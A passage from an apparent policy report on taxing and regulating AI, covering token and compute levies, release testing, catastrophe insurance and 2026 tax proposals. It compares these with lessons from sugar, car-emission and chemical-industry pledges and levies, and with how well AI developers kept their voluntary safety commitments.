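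Small changes to what a levy is charged on can change what a company does. Faivre and Cen note that a charge on electricity used rewards efficiency, while a charge on capacity reserved rewards accurate forecasts. Households near data centres pay partly for forecasts that turn out too high, so a charge on reserved capacity would fit their problem better.

### Who pays a levy on tokens?

Suppose each unit of the $20 AI service uses a fixed number of tokens, and the government charges $10 for the tokens in each unit. Buyers still take 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price. If *N* equal sellers each choose how much to sell, the price rises by *N*/(*N* + 1) of the levy.

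| Sellers | Price before | Price after | Share of levy passed on | Units before | Units after | Buyers' loss | Sellers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $65 | 50% | 40 | 35 | $188 | $375 |
| 2 | $46.67 | $53.33 | 67% | 53.3 | 46.7 | $333 | $333 |
| 5 | $33.33 | $41.67 | 83% | 66.7 | 58.3 | $521 | $208 |
| Many | $20 | $30 | 100% | 80 | 70 | $750 | $0 |

A single seller already charges the price that earns it the most profit, so it absorbs half of the levy to avoid losing more sales. Sellers in a crowded market have no profit to absorb it with. Sales fall by an eighth in every row, so competition changes who pays the levy much more than it changes the percentage cut in sales.

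These shares depend on demand being a straight line. If a 1% rise in price always cut sales by 2%, a single seller would charge twice its unit cost, and a $10 levy would raise its price by $20. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the market for AI, and Irwin and colleagues say economists still have to model how much of a token tax sellers would pass on to buyers.

### Which tokens should count?

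Irwin and colleagues would charge only final customers, so a company that bought a chatbot for its own operations would pay nothing. Korinek (2026) also separates final services from productive investment in *Future tax policy*. (Korinek serves unpaid on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) A charge on business inputs builds up along the supply chain and steers companies away from the cheapest way of working. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* compares a compute tax to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees without one.

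But employers buy AI for their own operations, so the exemption would leave out most of the AI that replaces workers. Whether to exempt business use therefore depends on whether automation does harm that companies ignore. If it does, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the charge should cover business use. Otherwise, covering it would mainly make goods more expensive.

Counting tokens is harder than reading an electricity meter. Models split text into tokens differently, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Only the provider sees how many tokens a model generates on the way to an answer, so it could misreport the number. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the reported count from outside, with a standard rate based on average use if that fails and inspection of the model as a last resort.

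Invoices would help tax authorities check reported token counts, since a provider that bills customers by the token can't easily report a smaller number to the tax office. They wouldn't help with flat monthly subscriptions, which aren't billed by the token. Companies such as Google, which run their own models on their own cloud, would in effect be checking themselves.

The same problem is worse for a levy on automated tasks. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks what would count as one robot. If an employer simply stops hiring, there is no layoff to tax, and a new company that uses AI from the start has no earlier staffing level for comparison.

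### When developers think the risk is small

Even a levy on the right activity can fail if the company that pays it disagrees with the regulator about the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one developer and a regulator with a fixed, more pessimistic view of the harm to outsiders. Suppose a new system is worth $100 million to its users, who pay the developer that much for it. The regulator expects it to do $150 million of harm, and the developer expects $40 million.

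If the government bills the developer afterwards for the actual damage, the developer expects to gain $60 million and releases the system. If the government instead charges the $150 million in advance, the developer holds back. An advance charge based on the regulator's own estimate can therefore lead to the right release decision, but it goes wrong when the developer could first test the system on a limited group of people.

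The best size for such a test depends on what the results might be worth, divided by the net harm of exposing one more person. An optimistic developer wants a bigger test because it expects good results and a profitable release. Suppose the chance of learning something grows with the square root of the number of testers, and the regulator wants 10,000 of them. By the paper's formulas, a developer that values the results twice as much as the regulator does would choose 40,000, even after paying for the harm the regulator expects.

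A higher charge per tester could bring that developer down to 10,000 testers, but the same charge would bring a developer that shared the regulator's view down to 2,500. The regulator can't set the right rate for each developer because it doesn't know what they believe, and developers would pretend to be worried to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a limit instead. The regulator allows a test on up to 10,000 people, reviews the results, and then either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so all of them would test on the maximum number of people, and the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each one is.

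A levy could copy this result if it took all of a developer's revenue once the developer passed 10,000 testers, so the weakness is in levies with a constant rate. The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the developer is right about the risk, the rule blocks useful systems. It has only one developer, which leaves out pressure from a rival that releases while the first is still testing. A test helps only if the developer can withdraw the system. Once people have downloaded an AI model, nobody can recall it, so the regulator can only allow the release or forbid it.

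Some developers already test in stages. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026 before any wider release. In their model, a developer tests in stages voluntarily only when it expects to bear enough of the harm itself, and even then it tests on more people than the regulator would like.

They think billing developers for actual damage works well when developers know much more about the risk than regulators do, the two sides broadly agree, and courts can make companies pay. The United States leans towards this approach, while the European Union's AI Act provides for supervised testing before full release.

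### Harm that nobody could pay for

Courts can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The average damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own average loss is only $100 million a year. A safety programme that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would save society $500 million a year but the developer only $50 million, so the developer wouldn't pay for it.

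An advance levy of $1 billion a year would make the developer take the whole risk into account, but if the amount were fixed, the developer would still gain nothing from the safety programme. The levy has to fall to $500 million when the risk halves, so someone has to keep reassessing the risk.

Insurers routinely charge according to risk. Suppose the law required the developer to insure itself for $200 billion. A premium that matched the risk would cost about $200 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $100 million in premiums and $50 million of its own expected loss. It would then pay for a safety programme costing $120 million, which it would have refused without the insurance. It would pay for the one costing $200 million only if the required cover were more than $300 billion.

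The premium only has this effect if the insurer checks how careful the developer is. Otherwise insurance makes the developer less careful, because it has less to lose from an accident (moral hazard). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases where insurers reduced risk and cases where they increased it. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. Others have cut prices to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information.

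Trout argues that insurance can do the most good for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since customers don't punish companies for those in advance. He recommends making it compulsory for a few leading developers, and only for the extreme risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover them all, so it would have no rivals to undercut on price. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to want the others inspected. Trout would bar each developer from setting up its own insurer instead.

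Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund the article. The market is unlikely to supply this cover by itself. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to price from, and they wouldn't need to charge for an accident that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to make a claim. For risks of that size, the remaining options are an advance levy based on the government's own estimate, or a rule that stops the release.

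### What governments had proposed and passed by late 2026

Representative Greg Casar's token tax is the most developed American proposal aimed at AI companies. Casar introduced the bill on August 6, and the House referred it to two committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was greater (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Both rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. Casar says that using both measures stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token (TaxProf Blog, *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*). A company that earned $100 million from AI but supplied $200 million worth of tokens, some of them free, would owe $4 million on the tokens instead of $3 million on the revenue.

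At those starting rates, the bill would raise money but do little to restrain companies. A company that keeps 97 cents of each dollar of revenue behaves as if its $20 unit cost were $20.62, and in the example its sales fall by less than 1%, whether or not it has rivals. Higher rates would restrain companies more, but the rates depend on national unemployment, which no company controls. An AI company whose customers lay off nobody would pay the same rate as one whose customers lay off thousands.

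The bill's treatment of freely downloadable models is better targeted. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that a company using such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. This taxes the choice to automate, but it requires the tax office to establish why a company has fewer workers.

Casar argues in Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* that, unlike a corporate income tax, a token tax would bring in money even if layoffs came before AI companies made a profit. Patel, who works at Brookings, and Gordon object that slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue. In the crowded market above, the two aims conflict only when the levy exceeds $40, because every increase up to that point raises more money and cuts sales further. A $2 levy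 raises $156 and cuts sales by 2.5%, while a $60 levy raises $1,200 and cuts them by 75%.

Other proposals would charge data centres. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an excise tax on the energy data centres use. Leddy reports that Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a bill to charge one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, and that Wyden has drafted a tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts.

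Ramzanali's survey shows that little of the debate over AI taxes concerns safety. Its 34 options include taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products, layoffs and wealth. None charges a developer for training a more dangerous model or releasing one too early, which are the choices developers face in formal models of AI races.

Virginia appears to have come closest to enacting a charge on AI. *Va. Has Nation's First Electricity Tax On Data Centers* (Koklanaris, 2026) reports that on June 29, 2026, the state enacted a budget that taxes the electricity data centres use. National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026) gives the rate as 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years, starting on July 1. The tax covers power that operators generate themselves, including wind and solar, and exempts centres that mainly provide internet access.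 It doesn't mention AI, but it applies to AI along with much other computing.

The state refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year, in proportion to each operator's use. Collections reach that limit when the industry uses about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Above that, the industry's total bill stops growing, but an operator still pays more if its share of use rises. If the industry used 60 billion kilowatt-hours, an operator with a tenth of the total would pay about 0.9 cents for one more kilowatt-hour. The refund therefore only slightly weakens each operator's reason to save power.

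Virginia also kept a much larger tax break. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) reports that exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax costs the state nearly $2 billion a year, more than three times what the new tax can raise. Together, the two measures still make building a data centre in Virginia cheaper than it would be under the ordinary tax rules.

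Taxes have one procedural advantage over safety laws in the United States. Faivre and Cen note that the Senate can pass major tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Most of the support for taxing AI companies in mid-2026 came from Democrats, though the Republican senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that the idea was "not bad".

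### Would buyers switch to foreign providers?

The most common objection to all these levies is that AI development would move abroad. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down at home and send it elsewhere, and Ostertag (2026) makes the same argument about investment in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. How much this matters depends on which harm the levy is meant to reduce. If a levy on electricity drives a data centre out of Ohio, it still relieves the strain on Ohio's grid. But moving the computers does little to cut carbon emissions or the risk of a catastrophe.

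A levy on domestic production can drive away buyers as well as data centres. Suppose many domestic companies can supply an AI service for $20 and foreign ones for $25. A $10 levy raises the domestic price to $30, so every buyer switches to a foreign provider. Sales fall from 80 units to 75, rather than to the 70 that would be sold at $30 without foreign competition. The treasury collects nothing, and the domestic companies lose all their customers.

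A border adjustment applies the levy to what people use in a country, wherever the supplier is, and exempts exports. Foreign providers then have to charge $35 while domestic companies charge $30, so buyers stay with the domestic companies, sales fall to 70 and the treasury collects $700. Domestic companies can still sell abroad at $20. Irwin and colleagues propose this for tokens, partly because it would let countries that use AI but don't host it share in the revenue. The European Union already collects value-added tax in a similar way from foreign companies that sell digital services to its residents.

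A token tax has gaps. A multinational could buy tokens through a subsidiary in another country, and a downloaded model has no seller to charge. Irwin and colleagues also discuss the objection that the leading AI countries could veto such a tax. How many buyers would switch to foreign or freely downloadable models depends on how good those models are.

Governments sometimes handle the same problem by giving companies back most of what they would pay. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes how emissions schemes in the European Union, China, California and South Korea discourage companies from leaving by giving them free permits, often in proportion to their output. These output-based permits work like Ino and Matsumura's allowance, so companies still have a reason to do less harm per unit. But if the permits cover the average company's whole bill, product prices don't rise, so buyers have no reason to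 use less.

Border adjustments are poorly suited to a levy on training. Customs officers would need to know how much computing went into a foreign model, and exempting exports makes no sense because the danger doesn't depend on where the customers live. A country could charge foreign developers for past training as a condition of selling there, much as the European Union charges importers of steel for the carbon emitted in making it. That would reach developers that need the country's customers, but not a foreign government or company that builds a dangerous system for its own use.

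## What happened in other industries that tried promises and levies?

Britain used both a levy and a voluntary programme to cut sugar in food and drink over the same years. In March 2016 the government announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which companies that make or import sugary drinks have paid since April 2018. The original rate was 24 pence a litre for drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence for those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing below 5 grams. Also in 2016, the government launched a programme that asked food companies to cut the sugar in the products children eat most by 20% by 2020, with no financial penalty for missing the target.

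The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) contains the official results. Averages for products sold in shops are weighted by sales.

| Products | Policy | Target | Period | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks covered by the levy | Levy | None | 2015–2020 | −46% |
| Packaged milk drinks, exempt from the levy | Voluntary programme | −20% by 2021 | 2017–2020 | −29.7% |
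| Food sold in shops | Voluntary programme | −20% by 2020 | 2015–2020 | −3.5% |
| Food sold in cafés, restaurants and takeaways | Voluntary programme | −20% by 2020 | 2017–2020 | −0.2% |

Shops also sold more of the foods in the programme, so the total sugar sold in them rose by 7.1%. Part of that rise came from the pandemic, when people ate more at home. Households bought 16% more of the drinks covered by the levy, but the total sugar in those drinks fell by 37%.

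### Was it the levy?

Drinks are much easier to change than most foods. A drinks company can replace sugar with sweetener and water, but sugar makes up much of the bulk of a chocolate bar. Chocolate lost only 0.9% of its sugar, while yogurts lost 13.5% and breakfast cereals 14.9%. Even cereals, the food category with the largest cut, missed the voluntary target and lost about a third as much sugar as drinks did in percentage terms.

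Drinks companies might also have cut some sugar without a levy. Tesco and Asda had announced plans to do so before March 2016, according to *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages*. In *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK*, Bandy, Scarborough and colleagues (2020) found that sugar sold per person in soft drinks fell by 30% between 2015 and 2018, but warned that four annual data points can't separate the levy's effect from earlier trends.

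Other countries give a rough idea of what promises alone can do. Under a pledge, four companies with about 81% of the Australian market cut the sugar in the drinks they sold by 21% from 2015, according to the Australian Beverages Council's *Sugar Reduction Pledge Delivers 21% Drop in Sugar Content of Non-Alcoholic Beverages* (2026). Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Soft drink sector cuts sugar content* reports that Dutch producers promised to cut the calories in soft drinks by 30% by 2025 and did so in 2021. The Australian figure comes from the industry, and its measure may not match the British one. If British companies would have matched the Australian cut without a levy, the levy accounts for a little more than half of their reduction.

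Two studies tie the change to the levy more closely. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tracked drinks on supermarket websites and compared them with juices and milk drinks, which were exempt. By February 2019 the share of drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar was 33.8 percentage points lower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued, while the exempt drinks barely changed.

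Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp (2023), in *Does a Spoonful of Sugar Levy Help the Calories Go Down?*, used weekly sales from about 45,000 shops. They relied on companies having changed their recipes at different times, for reasons such as the progress of their research. They estimate that the levy removed about 6,600 calories a year from the average person's diet, or 18 a day. Over 80% of that came from new recipes, mostly before anyone had paid the levy. Kemp works for A.G. Barr, the drinks company that supplied the data.

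### How the design shaped the response

The levy rewarded companies for making one large cut in sugar. A company that cut a drink from 10 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres to 4.9 saved the full 24 pence a litre, while one that stopped at 8.5 saved nothing. If the government had instead charged 2.4 pence a litre for each gram per 100 millilitres, the 10-gram drink would still have owed 24 pence, but the cut to 4.9 grams would have saved only about 12.

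A brand that cuts its sugar alone may lose customers to a sweeter one. Dickson and colleagues argue that the levy also made it predictable that competitors would cut too, and roughly how far, because the charge was large and every company could avoid it at the same sugar threshold. Every major brand that changed its recipe moved to just below 5 grams. A levy can therefore raise companies' costs and also help them coordinate, much as a credible pledge does in Banerjee and Wang's model.

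When a levy applies only above a threshold, companies tend to cut just enough to get below it. *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Brogaard and Vyas, 2026) found that drinks with 4.5 to 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml rose from 2% of sales by volume before the UK levy to 10% afterwards. In 2028 the government will lower the threshold from 5 grams to 4.5 and end the exemption for milk drinks, but Brogaard and Vyas expect the two changes together to remove only 0.3 calories a day per person. They also find that sugar consumption might fall further if companies kept their recipes and higher prices reduced sales, because a drink that goes from 4.9 grams to 4.4 avoids the levy with almost as much sugar as before.

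Market structure affected how companies responded. The soft drinks market had 57 companies in 2018. Eight of the ten largest sold drinks that the levy would hit, and six of those eight changed or withdrew more than half of these drinks. Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which dominate colas, and Red Bull and Monster, which dominate energy drinks, were the only major brands to keep their full sugar. Dickson and colleagues found that the average price of such drinks rose by about 56 pence a litre when the levy began, although the levy and the sales tax on it came to only 29 pence. Sales fell by about a fifth. As in the earlier example of a levy on tokens, a seller with market power can sometimes pass on more than the whole charge.

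Scarborough and colleagues found that the price of the most sugary drinks rose by only 7.5 pence a litre. They left out drinks that cost more than £1 a litre, such as Red Bull, and had no data on what customers actually paid.

The UK's soft drinks levy raised less money because manufacturers changed their recipes. The government had forecast £520 million in the first year and collected £240 million. By 2023–24 receipts had reached £338 million, 95% of it at the higher rate, according to HMRC and HM Treasury's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy consultation* (2025).

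### One threat that worked and one that didn't

Milk drinks are the closest thing in the British data to a fair test of a voluntary pledge. Their makers faced a problem more like that of other drinks companies, and they beat their voluntary target. But they also had a specific reason to fear a tax. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Childhood obesity* (2018) warned that milk drinks might lose their exemption from the levy after a review in 2020 if their makers made too little progress. Because the levy already existed, ending the exemption required only a small change.

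The same document threatened food companies with "mandatory and fiscal levers" if the voluntary programme failed. It failed, but no sugar tax on food followed. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) cites "significant practical difficulties" in using taxes to change food recipes. Food companies could probably see those difficulties in 2018. The contrast between drinks and food fits Segerson and Miceli's theory of threatened laws, though part of it is also because drinks recipes are easier to change.

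The government decided in 2025 to tax milk drinks, although their average sugar content had fallen by 32.4% since 2017. It had some reason to, since many individual products remained very sugary. But companies in other industries may conclude that meeting a voluntary target doesn't protect them from a levy, which would give them less reason to meet the next target.

### Ten years of promises from car makers

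In 1998 the European car makers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean makers promised the same level by 2009. The car makers made these promises to avoid European legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005). DieselNet's *EU: Cars* notes that the signatories sold about 90% of the region's new cars, so outside firms were a minor problem.

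New cars emitted an average of 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 1995. By 2008 the average had fallen to 153.5 grams, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010), so the industry had made about 70% of the cut it had promised. That reduction can't all be credited to the promise, because nobody knows how much emissions would have fallen without it.

Each association had promised an average across its members, and no company was bound to a share of the cuts. A maker of large, powerful cars could sell as many as it liked and leave the cuts to others, as some companies do in Dawson and Segerson's model. The research group ICCT blames the lack of individual obligations for annual cuts of only 0.6% to 2.2% between 1998 and 2006. Reaching the target from the 1995 level required cuts averaging about 2.2% a year, a pace the industry matched only in its best year of that period.

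The Commission monitored the industry's progress closely and published the results every year. By about 2006 it was clear that the industry would miss the target, and the Commission announced that it would legislate. New cars' average emissions then fell by about 3.3% in 2008, much faster than before. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for tighter rules, attributes the fall to the coming law but also to record oil prices and new national taxes on high-emission cars.

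The 2009 regulation set a limit for each manufacturer, averaging 130 grams across the industry. It covered 65% of each company's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015. A company over its limit had to pay for every car it registered that year: €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A manufacturer that sold a million cars and exceeded its limit by 10 grams would owe €710 million. The industry had paid nothing for missing the 1998 target by more than that.

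New cars' average emissions reached about 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2010, two years after ACEA's deadline. They fell to 119.6 grams in 2015, according to the European Commission's *Reported CO2 emissions from new cars continue to fall* (2016). Oil prices and national taxes also helped in those years, and the regulation covered the whole market, so there is no comparison group.

The official figures also overstate what the regulation achieved. They come from laboratory tests, and the ICCT later estimated that cars on the road emitted about 9% more than their test result in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015. A car rated at 170 grams in 2001 therefore emitted about 185 on the road, while one rated at 119.6 in 2015 emitted about 170. Test results fell by 30% over that period, but real emissions fell by only about 8%. Manufacturers had learned to do well in the test, and large penalties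 gave them more reason to do so.

### American chemicals without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required its members to follow codes on pollution and safety. In the programme's first decade, the association did not send independent inspectors or punish members that failed to follow the codes.

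Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). A law passed after Bhopal made American plants publish their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, allowing for each plant's size and line of business. The companies that joined were already dirtier than similar companies, and after the programme started they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit penalties, such a scheme attracts companies that want its good name and don't intend to change much.

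In a later study covering 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the kind of company that joins. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut accidents by more than two thirds, from a little over four a year per 100 plants to just over one.

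The theory of shared harm helps explain the difference. An accident destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and puts its name in the news, so much of the harm falls on the company itself. Members can also learn from each other how to prevent accidents, which makes the programme useful even without penalties. Routine emissions hurt the neighbours, and the blame is spread across an industry of many hundreds of companies, so each has little reason to spend money on reducing them. These estimates depend on how the researchers corrected for which companies join, and two studies by one team are weak support for a general rule.

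### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited thousands of companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 joined. They faced no penalty for missing the targets. Total emissions had halved by 1994, a year early.

The programme measured reductions from 1988, so it got credit for cuts that companies had made before it existed. Companies outside it were also making cuts, and researchers have disagreed ever since about how much of the overall decline the programme caused.

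- Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) studied 123 chemical companies and estimated that the programme cut emissions of the 17 chemicals by 28% between 1991 and 1993. They allowed for the kinds of company that joined, and found that companies facing tougher future rules and larger clean-up bills were more likely to do so.
- Gamper-Rabindran (2006) removed two of the chemicals, which damage the ozone layer and which companies had to phase out by law. In most of the industries in the study, little evidence of an effect remained.
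- Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) found that the companies that joined were already on a downward path, and attributed the cuts to that trend.
- Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam (2008) found that joining did reduce emissions, and that the EPA inspected participants less often afterwards.

The last finding suggests that a company might have kept a promise nobody enforced because it expected gentler treatment from the regulator. That incentive is a mild form of legal threat, and it harms the public if the avoided inspections would have found other problems. The studies that control most carefully for mandatory rules and earlier trends find the smallest effect, so the programme's true effect was probably well below 28%.

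In *Reality Check* (2007), Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected evaluations of seven voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, including 33/50. They found that most had some effect but none had a dramatic one, and that programmes aimed at energy use typically achieved cuts of around 5%. With Jhih-Shyang Shih, they later estimated that Climate Wise, an American programme for manufacturers, reduced energy costs by less than 10% and probably by less than 5%. Voluntary programmes usually start where cuts are cheap, and companies might have made some of those cuts anyway.

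### Levies that missed their target

A levy can do just as little. Norway introduced a carbon tax in 1991, with rates on some fuels among the highest in the world. Annegrete Bruvoll and Bodil Merethe Larsen (2004) estimated that it cut the country's carbon dioxide emissions in 1999 by only 2.3%. Energy-intensive industries such as metals were largely exempt because they competed with foreign producers, even though they could have made some of the cheapest cuts. The tax fell most heavily on people and companies with few alternatives, such as drivers.

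Britain's Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use that began in 2001, allows a direct comparison between a levy and a negotiated promise. Companies in energy-intensive industries could pay only 20% of the levy if they agreed to meet an efficiency target. Ralf Martin, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner (2014) compared manufacturing plants that paid the full rate with those that had the discount. Eligibility depended on older pollution rules, which they used to avoid comparing different kinds of plant. The full levy cut energy use per unit of output by about 18% more than the agreement and the reduced levy together, and electricity use by more than 22%. They found no significant effect on jobs or sales.

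Most of the plants that signed met their targets because the targets required little more than the plants would have done anyway, as in Meyer's example of Russia and the Kyoto Protocol.

Concentration explains less across these cases than the theory suggests. A handful of car groups missed a target that covered nearly the whole market, while dozens of drinks companies cut the sugar in their drinks by almost half. Monitoring doesn't explain the results either, because outsiders could measure car emissions and toxic releases, and those programmes did badly. The programmes that succeeded were the ones in which each company expected to lose money if it fell short. This supports the theory of threats, but researchers chose which industries to study, and each industry had its own reasons for change.

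### What does not carry over to AI

No company in these industries could expect to take the whole market for good by breaking ranks. A drinks company that kept its sugar when rivals cut theirs might gain some customers. The record of voluntary programmes is therefore more likely to overstate than understate what a promise to slow down would achieve among AI developers.

Sugar is also unusually easy to measure. The law requires companies to print it on the label, and a gram does the same harm in any drink. AI has no such unit. A threshold based on computing power would go out of date as quickly as a charge on computing power, and developers could keep their models just below it, as drinks companies kept sugar below 5 grams. Tests of a model's dangerous abilities might be a better basis, but test results can be misleading when large sums depend on them, as when cars emitted more on the road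 than in the laboratory.

The industries also changed slowly enough for governments to learn from failure. Seventeen years passed between the car makers' promise and full application of the law that replaced it. Drinks companies had two years' notice of the levy and used the time to change their recipes. AI developers release several generations of models in two years. A levy with a long notice period might take effect after the danger had arrived, while one with a short period would leave developers no time to adjust.

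The effect of a pledge or levy is hardest to measure for the worst accidents, because they are rare. The study that found Responsible Care reduced accidents had records from nearly 3,000 plants over 14 years. If five AI developers each ran a 1% risk of a very serious accident every year, together they would have about one every 20 years. A pledge or levy that halved the risk would reduce that to one every 40 years, and nobody could tell the difference from the accident record in time to act on it.

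## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept to it?

Serious AI accidents are too rare to show whether developers' promises have made anyone safer, but public documents record what developers promised and some of what they did afterwards.

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

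The July version covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so a developer that trailed the leaders could have launched new models that the commitments didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version included penalties, and the White House set up no way to check what companies did.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

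*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every test. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. A company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024.

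| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Early signatories did better, but the signing date probably matters less than the kind of company. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and they took the top six places. Inflection, the only one outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average.

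The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero, and none earned more than two of the three points. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure is possible with those scores. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make no such models met the tests automatically. These automatic passes added up to 13 percentage points to a company's total score.

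Scores based on published evidence can make a company look worse than it is, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company that describes its security in detail may help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points.

Companies can also score better than they deserve. All 16 earned a point for publishing what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

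Above all, Wang and colleagues didn't measure what each company did before it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that never signed, as King and Lenox did for chemical plants. So even a perfect score would show only that a company had complied, not that the commitments had changed what it did.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and say which risks it considered intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below the limits the company had set, it would not develop or deploy the model.

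Many companies met the deadline at the last moment. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists seven that released or updated a framework or progress report around the Paris summit, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The evaluator METR counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025. Four more companies had signed by then, bringing the total to 20, so eight still had no framework. The rush before Paris suggests that the Seoul promise led companies to write documents they would otherwise have written later or not at all.

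Having a framework didn't guarantee prompt reports on individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short account of its safety tests about three weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the frameworks, assigned models to safety levels. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, explains that a level 2 model can give instructions for making biological weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic had to strengthen its security and block dangerous answers. If it couldn't do so in time, it had to weaken the model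 or postpone the release.

The policy faced a test in February 2025, when safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make a biological weapon. Rivals were about to launch their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. The company delayed the release by almost a week to run more tests, which suggested that the model was less dangerous than staff had feared.

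In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The same month, it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. A company that writes its own standard can meet it by improving its security, changing the standard, or both.

### Clauses about careless rivals

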